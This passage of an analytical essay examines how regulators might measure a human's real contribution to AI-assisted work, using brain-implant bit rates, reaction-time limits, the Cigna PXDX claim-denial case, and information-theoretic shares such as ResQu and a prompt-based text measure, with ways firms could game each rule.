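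Jiang (2026) notes in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* that everyone in these measurements used a natural body and ordinary interfaces. The brain might contain a faster stream of plans that only better implants could reveal. The cube and card results are some evidence against that, but they don't settle it.

### What implants carry

Neuralink's record for cursor control is 11.32 bits per second, set by a trial participant known as P15, according to Chip.pl's *50 tysięcy godzin pracy ludzkiego mózgu nauczyło Neuralink nowej sztuczki* (2026). The previous record was 10.39. The score depends on how quickly and accurately the user selects targets. Neuralink measures it with a game called Webgrid, whose public version has a grid of 30 by 30 squares, according to ElonX's *How does Neuralink measure the performance of its interface?*. A correct choice among 900 squares carries about 9.8 bits, so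 on that grid the record would be slightly more than one correct selection per second.

Mistakes lower the score. With *N* equally likely targets and a probability *P* of hitting the right one, the standard formula for the bits in each selection, as given in *Comparing P300 flashing paradigms in online typing with language models*, is:

*B* = log₂ *N* + *P* log₂ *P* + (1 − *P*) log₂ [(1 − *P*) / (*N* − 1)]

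For a grid of 36 characters, perfect accuracy gives 5.17 bits per selection (*B*), and 90% accuracy gives about 4.19. Multiplying *B* by the number of selections per second gives the rate in bits per second.

Neuralink says its record exceeds what most able-bodied people achieve. According to Tesla Mag's *Neuralink* (2026), the company puts the average mouse user at 8 to 10 bits per second. However, *Comparison of Point-and-Click Performance Between the Brainfingers BCI and the Mouse* measured 4.8 to 6.4 bits per second for a mouse, and less than 0.5 for a brain-computer interface that needs no surgery. Laboratories use different tasks and formulas, so a regulator would have to test every device the same way.

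For text, researchers usually report words per minute. Neuralink's speech implant let one participant communicate at 75 words a minute in the first week, with 5.8% errors, according to *Neuralink подключила ИИ-агента Grok к нейроинтерфейсу для управления компьютером силой мысли* (2026), from the Russian technology site iXBT. Other Neuralink participants typed by imagining finger movements. UC Davis Health (2026) measured the average speed of Casey Harrell, who has the paralysing disease ALS, over nearly two years of using a speech implant at home. In another academic trial, described in Scientific American's *Brain implant allows people who are paralyzed to type using their thoughts*, a person with a spinal cord injury tried to move their fingers as if typing, and an AI model worked out which keys they meant. Zheng and Meister's assumption of five characters a word and 1 bit a character converts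 these speeds to bit rates, ignoring errors.

| Method | Words per minute | Bits per second |
|---|---|---|
| Speaking to an audience | 160 | 13 |
| Advanced typing | 120 | 10 |
| Neuralink speech implant, one participant | 75 | 6.3 |
| UC Davis speech implant, home use | 56 | 4.7 |
| Neuralink implant, imagined fingers | up to 40 | 3.3 |
| Academic implant, attempted typing | 22 | 1.8 |

Word-prediction software can make text appear faster without getting more information from the user. In a P300 speller, characters flash on a screen and electrodes on the scalp pick up the brain's response to the one the user wants. *Near-optimal P300 speller performance using large language models* calculates a minimum of 1.5 to 3 seconds per selection. Each selection carries at most 5.17 bits, so the user supplies at most about 1.7 to 3.4 bits per second. A language model may turn three selected letters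 into a whole sentence, but the user still supplies at most 15.5 bits.

Paradromics' *Think Fast* reports a far higher figure for the company's implant: over 200 bits per second, more than twenty times Neuralink's initial reported performance. Researchers played sounds to sheep and tested how well the researchers could identify those sounds from activity in the auditory cortex, the part of the brain that processes hearing. Paradromics (2026) reports averages of 201.9 bits per second in one sheep and 230.1 in another. The company used sounds because they can carry information quickly enough not to limit the measured rate. The result is a useful measure of the device, but it does not show how fast a person could send decisions, because the researchers chose the sounds.

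Jiang distinguishes the raw signals that electrodes record, the brain states that software can decode from them, and what the person selects, confirms or authorises. Each carries much less information than the one before. If the implant decodes Ruth's reactions to bridge designs while she watches television, she may supply information faster than she could express it on purpose. A law concerned with her decisions should base its limit on the rate at which she can confirm choices. Crediting reactions she doesn't notice would require a much higher limit, set by the device.

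In Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Elon Musk*, Musk forecasts that the limit will rise to 100 bits per second, then a thousand, and perhaps a million within five years. Zheng and Meister predicted that his brain would communicate with a computer at about 10 bits per second, a rate for which a telephone would be enough. So far, the cursor record is much closer to their prediction.

### A gigabyte a day

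Suppose Ruth sends information to the AI at 10 bits per second for eight hours without a break, and the firm produces one gigabyte of drawings and computer models that day. The hours and the output are invented. Ruth sends 10 × 8 × 3,600 = 288,000 bits, or 36 kilobytes. The firm's output is 8 billion bits, so she can account for at most about 0.0036% of it.

Her maximum stays below 0.1% under each of the following more generous assumptions. At 50 bits per second it is 0.018%, and at 200, roughly the rate Paradromics measured in sheep, it is 0.072%. Drawing files also contain a lot of repetition, so a gigabyte holds less than 8 billion bits of information. If the files could shrink to a tenth of their size without losing information, her maximum at 10 bits per second would rise from 0.0036% to 0.036%.

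Even a long history of input is small on this scale. Harrell produced close to 2 million words in nearly two years, which is about 10 million bits, or 1.25 megabytes. If Ruth had sent 10 bits per second for eight hours a day, 220 days a year, for ten years, and the AI had kept everything, it would have 79 megabytes from her. The regulator would then have to decide whether a note she wrote in year one counts as a new contribution each time the AI uses it.

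A better implant helps only temporarily if the AI is also improving. In *Brain-Computer Interfaces and AI Alignment*, niplav argues that merging mostly means faster interaction, and that if an implant makes people twice as good at supervising an AI, the gain disappears once the AI becomes twice as capable. Similarly, if Ruth's rate and the AI's output both double, her share of the bits stays the same.

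If a human-contribution rule required at least 1% of the bits to come from the human, then at 10 bits per second for eight hours, the firm could produce at most 3.6 megabytes a day. It could comply by leaving out the computer models and sending blurrier drawings, which would raise Ruth's share without giving her any more say. It could also pay Tom to roll dice and type the results into a file sent with the drawings, which would add human bits that have nothing to do with the bridge.

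### Ten bits that settle everything

If the AI prepares 1,024 complete plans and Ruth picks one, her choice carries 10 bits (log₂ 1,024 = 10). At Zheng and Meister's rate, she could supply that in one second, and it is about a billionth of the gigabyte. Yet her choice may determine where the bridge lands, whether wheelchair users can cross it and how much the town pays. Most of the other bits specify details the town may never look at, such as bolt positions or the lettering on the drawings.

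Angle makes a similar point with Hamlet, who spends a whole soliloquy on "to be or not to be", a choice between two options. His answer carries at most 1 bit however long he thinks. Ruth might spend a week visiting the site and talking to residents before choosing between two plans. Her choice would still carry at most 1 bit, although that work could be why she chooses well.

AI agents can do a lot of work from a short instruction. iXBT reports that Neuralink has tested a prototype in which a participant with ALS silently says "Hey, Neuralink" and describes a task, and the AI agent Grok then takes control of the computer and carries it out. A ten-word request carries about 50 bits by the typing estimate, even if the agent then makes thousands of clicks, but the participant still decided what the computer should do.

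Loosmore (2026), in *Leverage Laws*, defines the leverage of a task as the hours of human work an agent replaces, divided by the hours a person spends planning the task, answering the agent's questions and reviewing the result. If the agent replaces 40 hours of drawing and Ruth spends one hour on those three things, her leverage is 40. Loosmore expects leverage to rise as the person and agent build up shared context, because each message then conveys more. Questions and reviews could shrink towards nothing, leaving the person to supply only the information new to each task.

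Under a minimum-share rule, this would count against the firm. An AI that already knew Ruth's views on ramps would need fewer instructions from her, so her share would fall even if the bridges matched her wishes better. Her share would also fall if she were ceasing to matter, so we could not tell from the share alone which was happening.

### Counting only the bits that matter

The rule could instead count only bits that decide between materially different outcomes. Suppose the 1,024 plans fall into four groups, depending on whether the bridge is upstream or downstream and whether it has a ramp or a lift. Each group contains 256 variants that differ only in small details. Of the 10 bits needed to pick a plan, 2 pick the group and 8 pick the variant within it.

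If Ruth picks the group and the AI picks the variant, she supplies 2 bits, and both are material. If the AI picks the group and lets her choose the variant, she supplies 8 bits that make no important difference. A raw count would credit her with four times as much in the second arrangement. Counting only material bits would give her 2 in the first and 0 in the second.

Zheng and Meister already exclude irrelevant differences. They ignore how hard a typist strikes the keys, because the task is to copy a text and the force of a keystroke doesn't change what is typed. All the tasks they measured had some criterion for a correct result, and they accept that an information rate would be hard to define for activities such as dancing. Bridge design has some firm criteria, such as the load the deck must carry, but there is no correct answer to whether a ramp is worth losing two trees.

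Loosmore's theory has the same gap, because it counts only "useful" information without specifying exactly which bits are useful. He suggests, as one option, measuring what is new in a task by how unpredictable its description is to an agent that knows the context. This would show how much information Ruth gave the AI that it could not have guessed, but an unpredictable preference about lettering could score higher than a predictable instruction to make the bridge safe.

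People affected by a bridge will also disagree about which details matter. An engineer may treat the colour of the handrail as decoration, while a partially sighted pedestrian needs it to stand out from the deck. The spacing of the bolts can look minor even when it could cause the bridge to fail. If the firm can sort the plans into groups after Ruth has chosen, it can choose the groups so that she always seems to have made the important decision.

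A regulator could publish the groups in advance, perhaps by listing location, access, cost and safety as the material features of a footbridge. That should work reasonably well for products that many firms make in similar ways, but badly for a new kind of product, where nobody yet knows which choices will matter. A good list would still not measure the stakes, because Ruth's one refusal in a thousand would count for very few bits even if it prevented a collapse.

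### Using the limit in an inspection

The limit is most useful when it is zero. Tom's original login let him view designs but not change or stop them, so the examiner can rule out any contribution through it without studying the designs. The same is true of a screen that offers only an "approve" button and sends the design out whether or not he presses it.

A bandwidth limit can also disprove large claims. Suppose a firm says that Ruth personally dictated a 300,000-word safety report in one eight-hour day. At 160 words a minute, she could have dictated only 76,800 words, so most of the text must have come from somewhere else. If the firm instead says that she read a gigabyte of AI-written reports that day, the examiner can apply a limit to her reading. At 45 bits per second, the top of Zheng and Meister's range for reading, and 1 bit per character, she could have read about 1.3 million characters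 in eight hours, or about 1.3 megabytes of plain text.

Smaller claims are much harder to disprove. Suppose 500 firms all register Ruth as their human. If she divides an eight-hour day equally among them, each gets at most 576 bits at 10 bits per second. That is too little for her to be writing their reports, but enough for 57 choices among 1,024 plans. We can't tell from bandwidth whether she had time to understand the plans, because that depends on latency.

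The limit also cannot show whether Ruth used her capacity. That requires measuring the information she actually supplied. Her limit for an eight-hour day is 288,000 bits whether she rejects designs and moves ramps or approves everything the AI sends her, which supplies no information.

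## Latency: whether the human had time to take part

Latency is the time between new information reaching a system and the system's response to it. If a system responds before the human could have perceived the information, judged it and signalled a choice, the human did not shape that response.

Suppose Ruth's firm also operates a lifting footbridge over a canal. An AI runs the motor and Ruth supervises through her implant. A boy runs onto the deck just as it begins to rise, and the motor stops 40 milliseconds after a sensor detects him (a millisecond, or ms, is a thousandth of a second). If the firm says that Ruth stopped the bridge, an examiner can compare those 40 ms with the shortest time in which she could have done it:

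*shortest human response = perceiving + judging + signalling + delay in the link*

### How fast people respond

People need far more than 40 ms to respond, even when they have nothing to judge. In *Factors influencing the latency of simple reaction time*, Woods, Wyma and colleagues (2015) asked 1,469 adults to press a mouse button as soon as a bull's-eye appeared on a screen. The average time was 231 ms, or 213 ms after subtracting the delay in the monitor and mouse. They estimated that noticing the bull's-eye took about 131 ms and that moving the finger took most of the rest. They counted any press within 110 ms as a false alarm, and an examiner could reject the firm's claim about Ruth on the same grounds.

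An implant might let Ruth act without moving her finger, but her brain would still need time to respond to what she sees. *Stimulus-dependent deliberation process leading to a specific motor action* reports a characteristic electrical response at the back of the head roughly 100 to 115 ms after the image changed. Participants took about 265 ms to press a key when an arrow pointed right.

Choosing between responses takes longer. In *Age-related slowing of response selection and production* (Woods, Wyma and colleagues, 2015), 1,466 adults pressed one button for a blue P and another for an orange P or an F of either colour. Their responses took 550 ms on average, including about 319 ms to tell the letters apart and select a button. The average rose from 472 ms in the youngest group to 590 ms in the oldest.

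Response time also usually grows with the number of options. In the version of Hick's law given in *Information Theory and Cognition*, response time is proportional to log(*M* + 1), where *M* is the number of equally likely signals and the 1 stands for the possibility that no signal comes. Going from one signal to seven would therefore triple the time. However, according to *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes*, some researchers found that the number of options stopped affecting response time once people had trained enough.

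When Ruth chooses a bridge design, reading will take much longer than any of this. Adults in *No Correlation Between Articulation Speed and Silent Reading Rate* read silently at 252 words a minute. If the AI sends Ruth a 300-word summary of each of eight designs, she needs about nine and a half minutes just to read them. Deliberate judgement has no standard duration, and Ruth may need a week to choose a bridge even though the blindfolded speedcuber studied his cube in seconds.

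An examiner should therefore compare a response with the fastest plausible human time. The average would be too strict, because about half of honest responses are faster than that. In the letter task, a person's response times typically varied by about 160 ms either side of their average, and Woods and colleagues accepted answers from 250 ms onwards.

The delay in the link varies even more. A P300 speller needs at least 1.5 seconds per selection, while the holder of Neuralink's cursor record probably needs a little under a second. The cursor time includes seeing the target and steering to it, so the implant's own delay must be shorter. Ruth would need eight seconds to speak a ten-word instruction through an implant at 75 words a minute. Ordinary computers also add delay, up to 100 ms in some laboratories, so a regulator would have to time each device separately.

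### Actions, decisions and standing instructions

Ruth did not stop the motor when the boy ran onto the deck. But she had decided months earlier, in the spring, that the deck must stop whenever anyone is on it, even if that leaves a boat stranded in the current.

A human can take part on three time scales. The shortest is the single action, such as stopping the motor. The next is the decision, such as whether to raise the bridge for a late boat while children are walking home from school. Ruth might need twenty seconds to make that decision. The longest is the standing instruction, which may stay in force for years and lets Ruth govern the bridge even if she is absent from every action.

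Lawmakers therefore have to specify which time scale a human-contribution rule covers. If they require a human in every action, Ruth's firm can comply only by making the bridge slower to stop. If they accept any standing instruction, the owner abroad will count as contributing for as long as the firm exists.

Timing is still useful for checking instructions. If the AI drafts a 5,000-word safety policy and Ruth signs it thirty seconds later, she has not read it, because reading it would take about twenty minutes. Similarly, if she last revised the policy before delivery robots began using the bridge, and it covers only people, the AI must have decided for itself whether to stop for a robot.

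### Cigna's 1.2 seconds

In March 2023, the news organisation ProPublica reported on PXDX, a system that the US health insurer Cigna used to reject claims. Cigna had a list of the tests and procedures it accepted for particular illnesses. An algorithm flagged claims that did not match the list, and company doctors signed the denials in batches. Over two months in 2022, they denied more than 300,000 claims and spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each, according to company documents. A former Cigna doctor said that submitting fifty denials took ten seconds.

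At 252 words a minute, a person can read five words in 1.2 seconds. That is long enough to choose between two buttons but much too short to study a medical history, and former employees said the doctors did not see patient records. However, a doctor with this average could still have studied a few claims carefully. One doctor rejected about 60,000 claims in a month, which would take 20 hours at 1.2 seconds each. If she had spent five minutes on each of 100 claims, she would have had 0.7 seconds for each of the other 59,900. The average is still strong evidence that she did not study most of the claims.

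Judge Dale Drozd of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California let part of a lawsuit by patients against Cigna continue in his *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025). Under the patients' health plans, a medical director would determine whether care was medically necessary. Drozd rejected Cigna's reading, under which an algorithm could decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". California law also reserves such denials for licensed health professionals, and he wrote that, as alleged, doctors who spent 1.2 seconds on each request could not even oversee the algorithm. At that stage he had to assume the patients' allegations were true, so he made no finding about what the doctors actually did.

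Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025) explains that Drozd dismissed a separate claim for unpaid benefits because the patients had not identified the plan terms entitling them to the money. Three of the six patients also lost their claims about the algorithm because Cigna had evidence that it was never used on their cases.

In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), Cigna calls the 1.2-second figure inaccurate. It says its doctors reviewed the procedure, the diagnosis code and the coverage policy before approving a denial, and that they could work efficiently because the coverage policies already drew on scientific evidence.

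This last point is a defence based on standing instructions. If medical experts put careful judgement into the list, each denial may just carry out their decisions, as in the ICO's payment card example. But Cigna's plans promised that a medical director would determine medical necessity, so Drozd looked at who made the individual decisions.

The doctors' caseloads provide a check that does not depend on the disputed figure. The doctor who rejected 60,000 claims in a month rejected 121,000 in the first two months of 2022, according to the internal scorecard that ProPublica saw. That is about 3,000 a day over roughly 40 working days. Even if she did nothing else for eight hours a day, she had about 9.5 seconds per claim, enough to read about 40 words. Cigna did not respond to detailed questions about these numbers.

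On 30 October 2026, the patients asked the court to let them sue on behalf of 3 million people (Hoff, 2026, *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit*). The trial is set for 30 November 2027, according to the two sides' *Joint Stipulation* (2026).

### Waiting without thinking

If a regulator responded to cases like this by setting a minimum time for each decision, a firm could comply without adding any thought, for instance by programming the AI to hold each result for ten minutes. Tom, the engineer who never opens a file, could open one at nine in the morning and approve it at five. The log would record eight hours of review even if he did not read the file.

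A second, slower review does not guarantee good judgement either. Cigna refused to pay for a $350 blood test that had confirmed Nick van Terheyden's vitamin D deficiency. When he appealed, another Cigna doctor reviewed the case and upheld the denial because his records showed no earlier deficiency, although he could hardly have documented one without a test. An independent doctor later found that the test had been necessary, and Cigna paid.

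A mandatory pause also does the most harm where speed matters most. One minute adds about 0.2% to an eight-hour design job, and few clients would notice. On the lifting bridge, the boy could die because of a one-minute delay. A regulator could exempt emergency stops and instead require a person to write and regularly revise the instructions for them. Firms would then have a reason to describe routine work as urgent, so the exemption would need a narrow definition.

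### A minimum time or a daily cap

A regulator could instead limit how many decisions one person may make in a day. Suppose an insurer's AI flags claims for doctors to review, and the regulator wants doctors to spend an average of five minutes on each. A minimum-time rule would prevent a doctor from signing a claim until it had been open for five minutes, while a cap would limit each doctor to 96 claims in an eight-hour day.

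Under the minimum-time rule, one doctor could open all 3,000 claims at nine o'clock, wait five minutes, and then sign them in batches of fifty, at ten seconds a batch. She would finish at a quarter past nine, and every claim would have been open for the required time. Under the cap, the insurer would need 32 doctors.

The regulator could fix the minimum-time rule by letting doctors open only one claim at a time. This would also limit each doctor to 96 claims a day, but it would waste much of their time. Suppose 80 of a doctor's 96 claims are easy and need one minute each, while the other 16 are hard and need 25 minutes each. Under the cap, she can finish in eight hours. Under the revised minimum-time rule, the easy claims take 400 minutes, 320 of them spent waiting, and the whole caseload takes more than thirteen hours.

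The cap is therefore the better rule here, and it is easier to enforce because an inspector can count signatures without studying screen logs. The cap has to apply across all of a person's employers, or 500 firms could each register Ruth and stay within the limit. The regulator must also define what counts as one decision, since an insurer could otherwise bundle fifty claims and treat them as one.

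A doctor could still sign her 96 claims in twenty seconds. The insurer gains less from this than it did when one doctor could sign everything, because it now needs 32 doctors, but it might find 32 who will sign without reading for a small fee. Timing can disprove a contribution but not prove one. If an inspector finds that a doctor signed 3,000 claims in a day, she cannot have spent five minutes on each, but if she signed 96, the inspector cannot tell from the count whether she read any of the files.

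## Measuring the information the human did supply

If a firm also records what its AI recommended and what the human then decided, an inspector can check how well the recommendations predict the decisions. Two published formulas estimate an information share, the fraction of the information in an output that comes from the human.

### Entropy and a yes-or-no decision

Suppose Ruth's firm also inspects old footbridges for the town. For each bridge, the AI recommends "yes" (keep it open) or "no" (close it), and Ruth decides. In this invented example, half of the recommendations and half of her decisions over a year are "yes".

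*Entropy* measures how uncertain you are about an outcome before you learn it. For an outcome *Z* whose possible values *z* have probabilities *p*(*z*), it is:

*H*(*Z*) = −Σ *p*(*z*) log₂ *p*(*z*)

Ruth's decisions have an entropy of 1 bit, because she says "yes" and "no" equally often. If she said "yes" 95% of the time, the entropy would be only 0.29 bits, since anyone who guessed "yes" would usually be right.

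*Conditional entropy*, written *H*(*Z*|*Y*), is the average uncertainty about *Z* that remains once you know something else, *Y*. Here *Y* is the AI's recommendation. If Ruth always follows it, nothing remains. If she departs from it at random in 5% of cases, you can predict each decision with 95% confidence, and what remains is:

*H*(*Z*|*Y*) = −0.95 log₂ 0.95 − 0.05 log₂ 0.05 ≈ 0.29 bits

*Mutual information* is the difference between the two, *H*(*Z*) − *H*(*Z*|*Y*). Knowing the recommendation reduces uncertainty about the decision by this amount, in this case 0.71 bits.

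### The ResQu model

In a model called ResQu, short for "responsibility quantification", the human gets credit for whatever the machine leaves uncertain. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, define the human's share of an outcome *Z* as:

*Resp*(*Z*) = *H*(*Z* | *Y*₁ … *Y*ₘ, *Y*ₐ, *Y*ₛ) / *H*(*Z*)

*Y*₁ to *Y*ₘ are the machine's measurements, *Y*ₐ is its analysis of them, and *Y*ₛ is the action it selects. If the recommendation captures everything relevant about the AI, Ruth's share is 0.29 / 1 = 0.29. If she always agreed with the recommendation, her share would be 0.

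Douer and Meyer applied the formula to a weapon that classifies objects as targets or harmless and leaves the final decision to an operator. They assumed a perfectly rational operator with some information of her own. If the machine is more than twice as good as she is at telling targets from harmless objects, her share drops below 20%, and at three times it is close to zero. If the two are equally good, her share is 40% to 60% when both are accurate and 60% to 80% when both are poor, because she has little reason to rely on a poor machine. An operator who must authorise every attack can have the same share as one who need only stop the attacks she disagrees with. Douer and Meyer conclude that simply demanding a human in the loop can be "misleading and futile".

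### Sixty students and a red light

Real people are not perfectly rational, so Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, tested the model in two laboratory experiments. In the first, 60 students played quality inspectors in an imaginary factory. Each item appeared as a rectangle, and defective items were taller on average, though the heights overlapped. A red or green light showed an automatic aid's verdict. The two kinds of rectangle were easy to tell apart for half of the students and hard for the other half. Everyone used both a weak aid, which was right 69% of the time, and a strong one, which was right 87%. They did 100 trials with each aid, and the first 50 were practice.

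The second experiment gave 30 more students the hard rectangles and two strong aids. One aid was set to balance the two kinds of error the same way the students' payoffs did. The other was set so cautiously that it flagged 80% of the items, and only about half of those were defective.

The theoretical share is the share a perfectly rational inspector would have. The measured share comes from applying the formula to what the students did. The felt share is the students' own rating of their contribution, on a scale from 1 to 7.

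| Rectangles | Aid | Theoretical share | Measured share | Felt share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | Weak | 69% | 77% | 4.3 |
| Hard | Strong | 12% | 46% | 2.5 |
| Easy | Weak | 87% | 85% | 4.9 |
| Easy | Strong | 47% | 60% | 3.9 |
| Hard (second experiment) | Strong | 12% | 43% | 2.3 |
| Hard (second experiment) | Strong, overcautious | 73% | 85% | 4.2 |

Across these six averages, the measured share correlated closely with both the theoretical share (0.98) and the felt share (0.94). However, the students' sense of their contribution depended more on how good they thought the aid was than on what they had contributed. Asking Ruth how much she contributes would therefore be a poor substitute for checking, even if she had no reason to exaggerate.

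The model was least accurate when students had a strong aid and rectangles that were hard to classify. They overrated their own judgement, and their share of the contribution was 46%, whereas a rational inspector's would have been 12%. Their extra contribution made the results worse, because they would have done better to ignore the rectangles and follow the light.

The result for the overcautious aid should also concern regulators, because a firm could raise its human's score by making its AI less useful. The aid roughly doubled the students' measured share, from 43% to 85%, although they were no better at judging rectangles.

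### What the ratio leaves out

Suppose Ruth and the AI both notice a crack, and either would have closed the bridge without the other. Her decision is predictable from the recommendation, so ResQu gives her no credit for it. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (Riedl and Rosas, 2026) describes a method that distinguishes such cases. It divides the information that two sources carry about an outcome into what only one of them has, what both have, and what appears only when you combine them. For example, if the AI knows how much a parade will weigh and Ruth knows how much the bridge can bear, they need both numbers to tell whether the parade is safe.

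Under ResQu, Ruth gets credit for what only she knows and for everything that comes from combining the two sources, but not for what both know. If an examiner calculated the AI's share the same way, the AI would also get credit for the combined part. The two shares could add up to more than 100% in the parade case and to nothing in the crack case. Dividing the overlap requires another rule, such as the Shapley value from game theory. Researchers also disagree about how to calculate the parts, and Riedl and Rosas say no method is best for every purpose.

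A person who works entirely through the AI gets no credit either. The owner abroad has a share of zero because the firm builds whatever the AI selects, so knowing the AI's selection leaves no uncertainty about the outcome.

The share also depends on how the examiner describes the outcome. Suppose the Ruth who stops one new bridge in a thousand works with an AI that recommends building every one. If the outcome is "built or not built", only her decisions make it vary, so her share is 100%. If the outcome is which of 1,024 equally likely plans the town gets, if any, the AI's choice of plan supplies nearly all of the roughly 10 bits, and Ruth's share falls to about 0.1%, although she has done nothing differently.

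In *From Formulation to Articulation*, an article on AI-assisted mathematics, Tian and Narayanan (2026) argue that a percentage split between human and machine has no stable meaning unless you say what it measures. Time spent, amount of text and importance to the result can all give different percentages. They would prefer that authors describe who did what. Ruth's case shows that an examiner who chooses to measure information must also specify the outcome.

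### Judging a single decision

ResQu gives an average over many decisions, but an investigator may need to judge only one. Douer and Meyer adapt their model to past events in *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023). If the same person has made many similar decisions, the investigator can apply the original formula to the records, as long as the person and the system did not change much over the period. For a single decision, the paper proposes two other measures.

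One measures how far the human's own evidence should have moved her conclusion. The investigator works out how likely each possible situation was in the light of the machine's evidence alone, the human's alone, and both together. With *D* as a standard measure of the distance between two sets of probabilities (the Jensen-Shannon distance), the human's share is:

*D*(both, machine alone) / [*D*(both, machine alone) + *D*(both, human alone)]

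In one example, an alarm goes off. The alarm alone implies a 72% chance that the danger is real. What the operator has seen for herself puts the chance at 1%, and the two together put it at 8%. The combined figure is much closer to hers than to the machine's, so her share is 79%, even though the machine is generally the better detector.

The other measure is how reasonable her action was. If *U* is the average payoff she could expect from an action, given everything she knew, the score is:

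*e*^*U*(chosen action) / *e*^*U*(best action)

The operator ignored the alarm, and the danger turned out to be real. She still scores 1, the maximum, because ignoring the alarm had an expected payoff of 7.6, compared with −8.4 for acting on it. This score is fair because she made a good decision and was unlucky.

Both measures need facts that an examiner may not have. The first requires knowing what Ruth saw when she looked at a bridge, and it assumes that she combined this perfectly with the AI's evidence. The second depends on the units of the payoffs. In one of Douer and Meyer's cases, the second-best action scores 78%. If you restated the same payoffs in units a tenth of the size, making every number ten times larger, the score would fall below 10%.

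### How much of a report came from the prompt

Much of a hybrid's output is text, which has far more possible outcomes than "yes" and "no". *Measuring Human Contribution in AI-Assisted Content Generation* (Xie, Qi and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to estimate how much of a text came from the human's input. The model gives a probability for each possible next token (a word or part of a word). Multiplying the probabilities of all the tokens in a text *y* gives the probability of the whole text, *p*(*y*). The text's self-information is *I*(*y*) = −log *p*(*y*), which is high if the text is improbable.

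The examiner then repeats the calculation with the human's input *x* placed before the text, which gives *I*(*y*|*x*). The drop in surprise is the mutual information between input and output, and the human's share is:

*share* = [*I*(*y*) − *I*(*y*|*x*)] / *I*(*y*)

Suppose an inspection report contains 2,000 bits for a model without Ruth's notes and 1,400 bits for the same model given the notes. Her share is the difference, 600 bits, divided by 2,000, or 30%. Unlike ResQu, this method can credit the owner abroad if her page of goals is in the input and makes the report easier to predict.

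Xie and colleagues tested the measure on 2,000 originals in each of four domains: news articles, poems, scientific paper abstracts and patent abstracts. They asked AI models to polish the full text, or to write a new one from a summary, a title or (except for poems) a subject of a few words. The measured share fell in that order in every domain, as it should, since each input gave the model less information than the one before. The share also fell when the model wrote a longer text from the same title.

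Three people then compared 1,500 pairs of texts and judged which had the larger human contribution. Their majority verdict matched the measure in 95.93% of pairs. This is encouraging, but the test included only pairs whose scores differed by more than 0.1, and most disagreements came from pairs that differed by less than 0.2. A regulator would have the most trouble with close cases like these.

They also tried the measure on real conversations with ChatGPT. The human share was 93% for a user who pasted in a story and asked for it to be rewritten in the second person, and 16% for a user who asked for fifty words about an animal half elephant and half mouse.

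Often nobody has kept the input. For these cases Xie and colleagues estimate the least a human must have supplied. They reason that if a prompt really produced a text, the text should not look very surprising to a model that has seen the prompt. They therefore set a limit, *c*, on the average surprise per token that a plausible prompt would leave. For a text of *N* tokens, the smallest possible share is:

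*minimum share* = [*I*(*y*) − *N* × *c*] / *I*(*y*)

A result below zero means the text could have come from almost no human input. This estimate agreed with the human judges on 92.87% of the same pairs. It is only a minimum, because any text could also have come from a prompt that contained the whole text and an instruction to repeat it.

### Full marks for flipping a coin

If Tom took over Ruth's inspections and flipped a coin for each bridge, his decisions would be independent of the AI's recommendations. The conditional entropy and the total entropy would both be 1 bit, so his share under ResQu would be 1.0.

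The next table compares him with other reviewers, assuming that the AI is right about 95% of bridges and makes both kinds of mistake equally often.

| Reviewer | Departs from the AI | Human's share | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 0% | 0 | 95% |
| Corrects every AI mistake | 5% | 0.29 | 100% |
| Reverses 5% at random | 5% | 0.29 | 90.5% |
| Flips a coin | 50% | 1.0 | 50% |
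| Reverses everything | 100% | 0 | 5% |

The expert who corrects every mistake gets the same share as someone who overrules the AI at random, and the coin-flipper gets a larger share than either. The person who reverses every recommendation changes every result but gets a share of zero, because his choices are perfectly predictable. If a rule required a human share of 20%, Tom could meet it by reversing about 3% of the recommendations at random. To reach 50%, he would need to reverse only 11%.

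This does not make ResQu wrong for its original purpose. Douer and Meyer assume no random noise inside the system, so anything not explained by the machine must come from the human's own information and judgement. A legal rule would give firms a reason to add noise. The students with hard rectangles show that a high share can go with poor work even when nobody is trying to cheat.

Random input can also inflate the score for texts. Suppose Tom types 400 random digits and tells the AI to print them in an appendix. Each digit carries about 3.3 bits, so he has supplied about 1,330 bits. If the rest of the report contains 2,000 bits and he supplied none of them, his share is about 40%. Xie and colleagues tested two ways of inflating the score, telling the model to choose words it rarely uses and telling it to imitate human writing. Neither made much difference, but neither involved putting random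 material into the prompt.

Tom can do even better without dice by having one AI write the report and asking another to polish it lightly. The second AI's output will be almost entirely predictable from the text he pastes in, so nearly all of it will count as his under the measure. Xie and colleagues suggest that authors document their original input, but a record of what Tom entered would not prove that he thought of it.

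### Adding quality or consistency

The simplest fix is to count only information about the right answer. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration (2026)* values an AI's information by how much it adds to what the human already knows. An examiner could apply the same idea in reverse, by measuring how much Ruth's decision adds to what we already know about a bridge's true state from the AI's recommendation. By this measure, the expert who corrects every mistake adds 0.29 bits per bridge, and everyone else in the table, including the coin-flipper, adds nothing.

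This measure requires knowing the right answer, perhaps by having engineers dismantle a sample of the bridges. As with any quality test, the most a human can add also shrinks as the AI improves. If the AI were right about 999 bridges in 1,000, even a perfect reviewer could add only 0.011 bits per bridge. The measure also cannot score choices that have no right answer, such as choosing between a ramp and two trees. Douer and Meyer's score for reasonableness might help with those, but somebody would have to choose the payoffs.

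A consistency condition avoids this problem. The examiner could take cases in which the human overruled the AI, disguise them and present them again some months later. Ruth should overrule most of them again, for much the same reasons. The reviewer who reverses 5% at random would overrule about 5% of them again, and the coin-flipper about half.

Honest people also change their minds, so the examiner could not demand perfect agreement. Tom could also defeat the test by following a pointless rule. If the disguise left the bridges' names alone, he could reject every bridge whose name starts with B and be completely consistent without contributing any judgement. A regulator could combine the two conditions by checking quality in cases the facts can settle and consistency in the rest, though Tom's rule might still pass the consistency check.

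### The score depends on who calculates it

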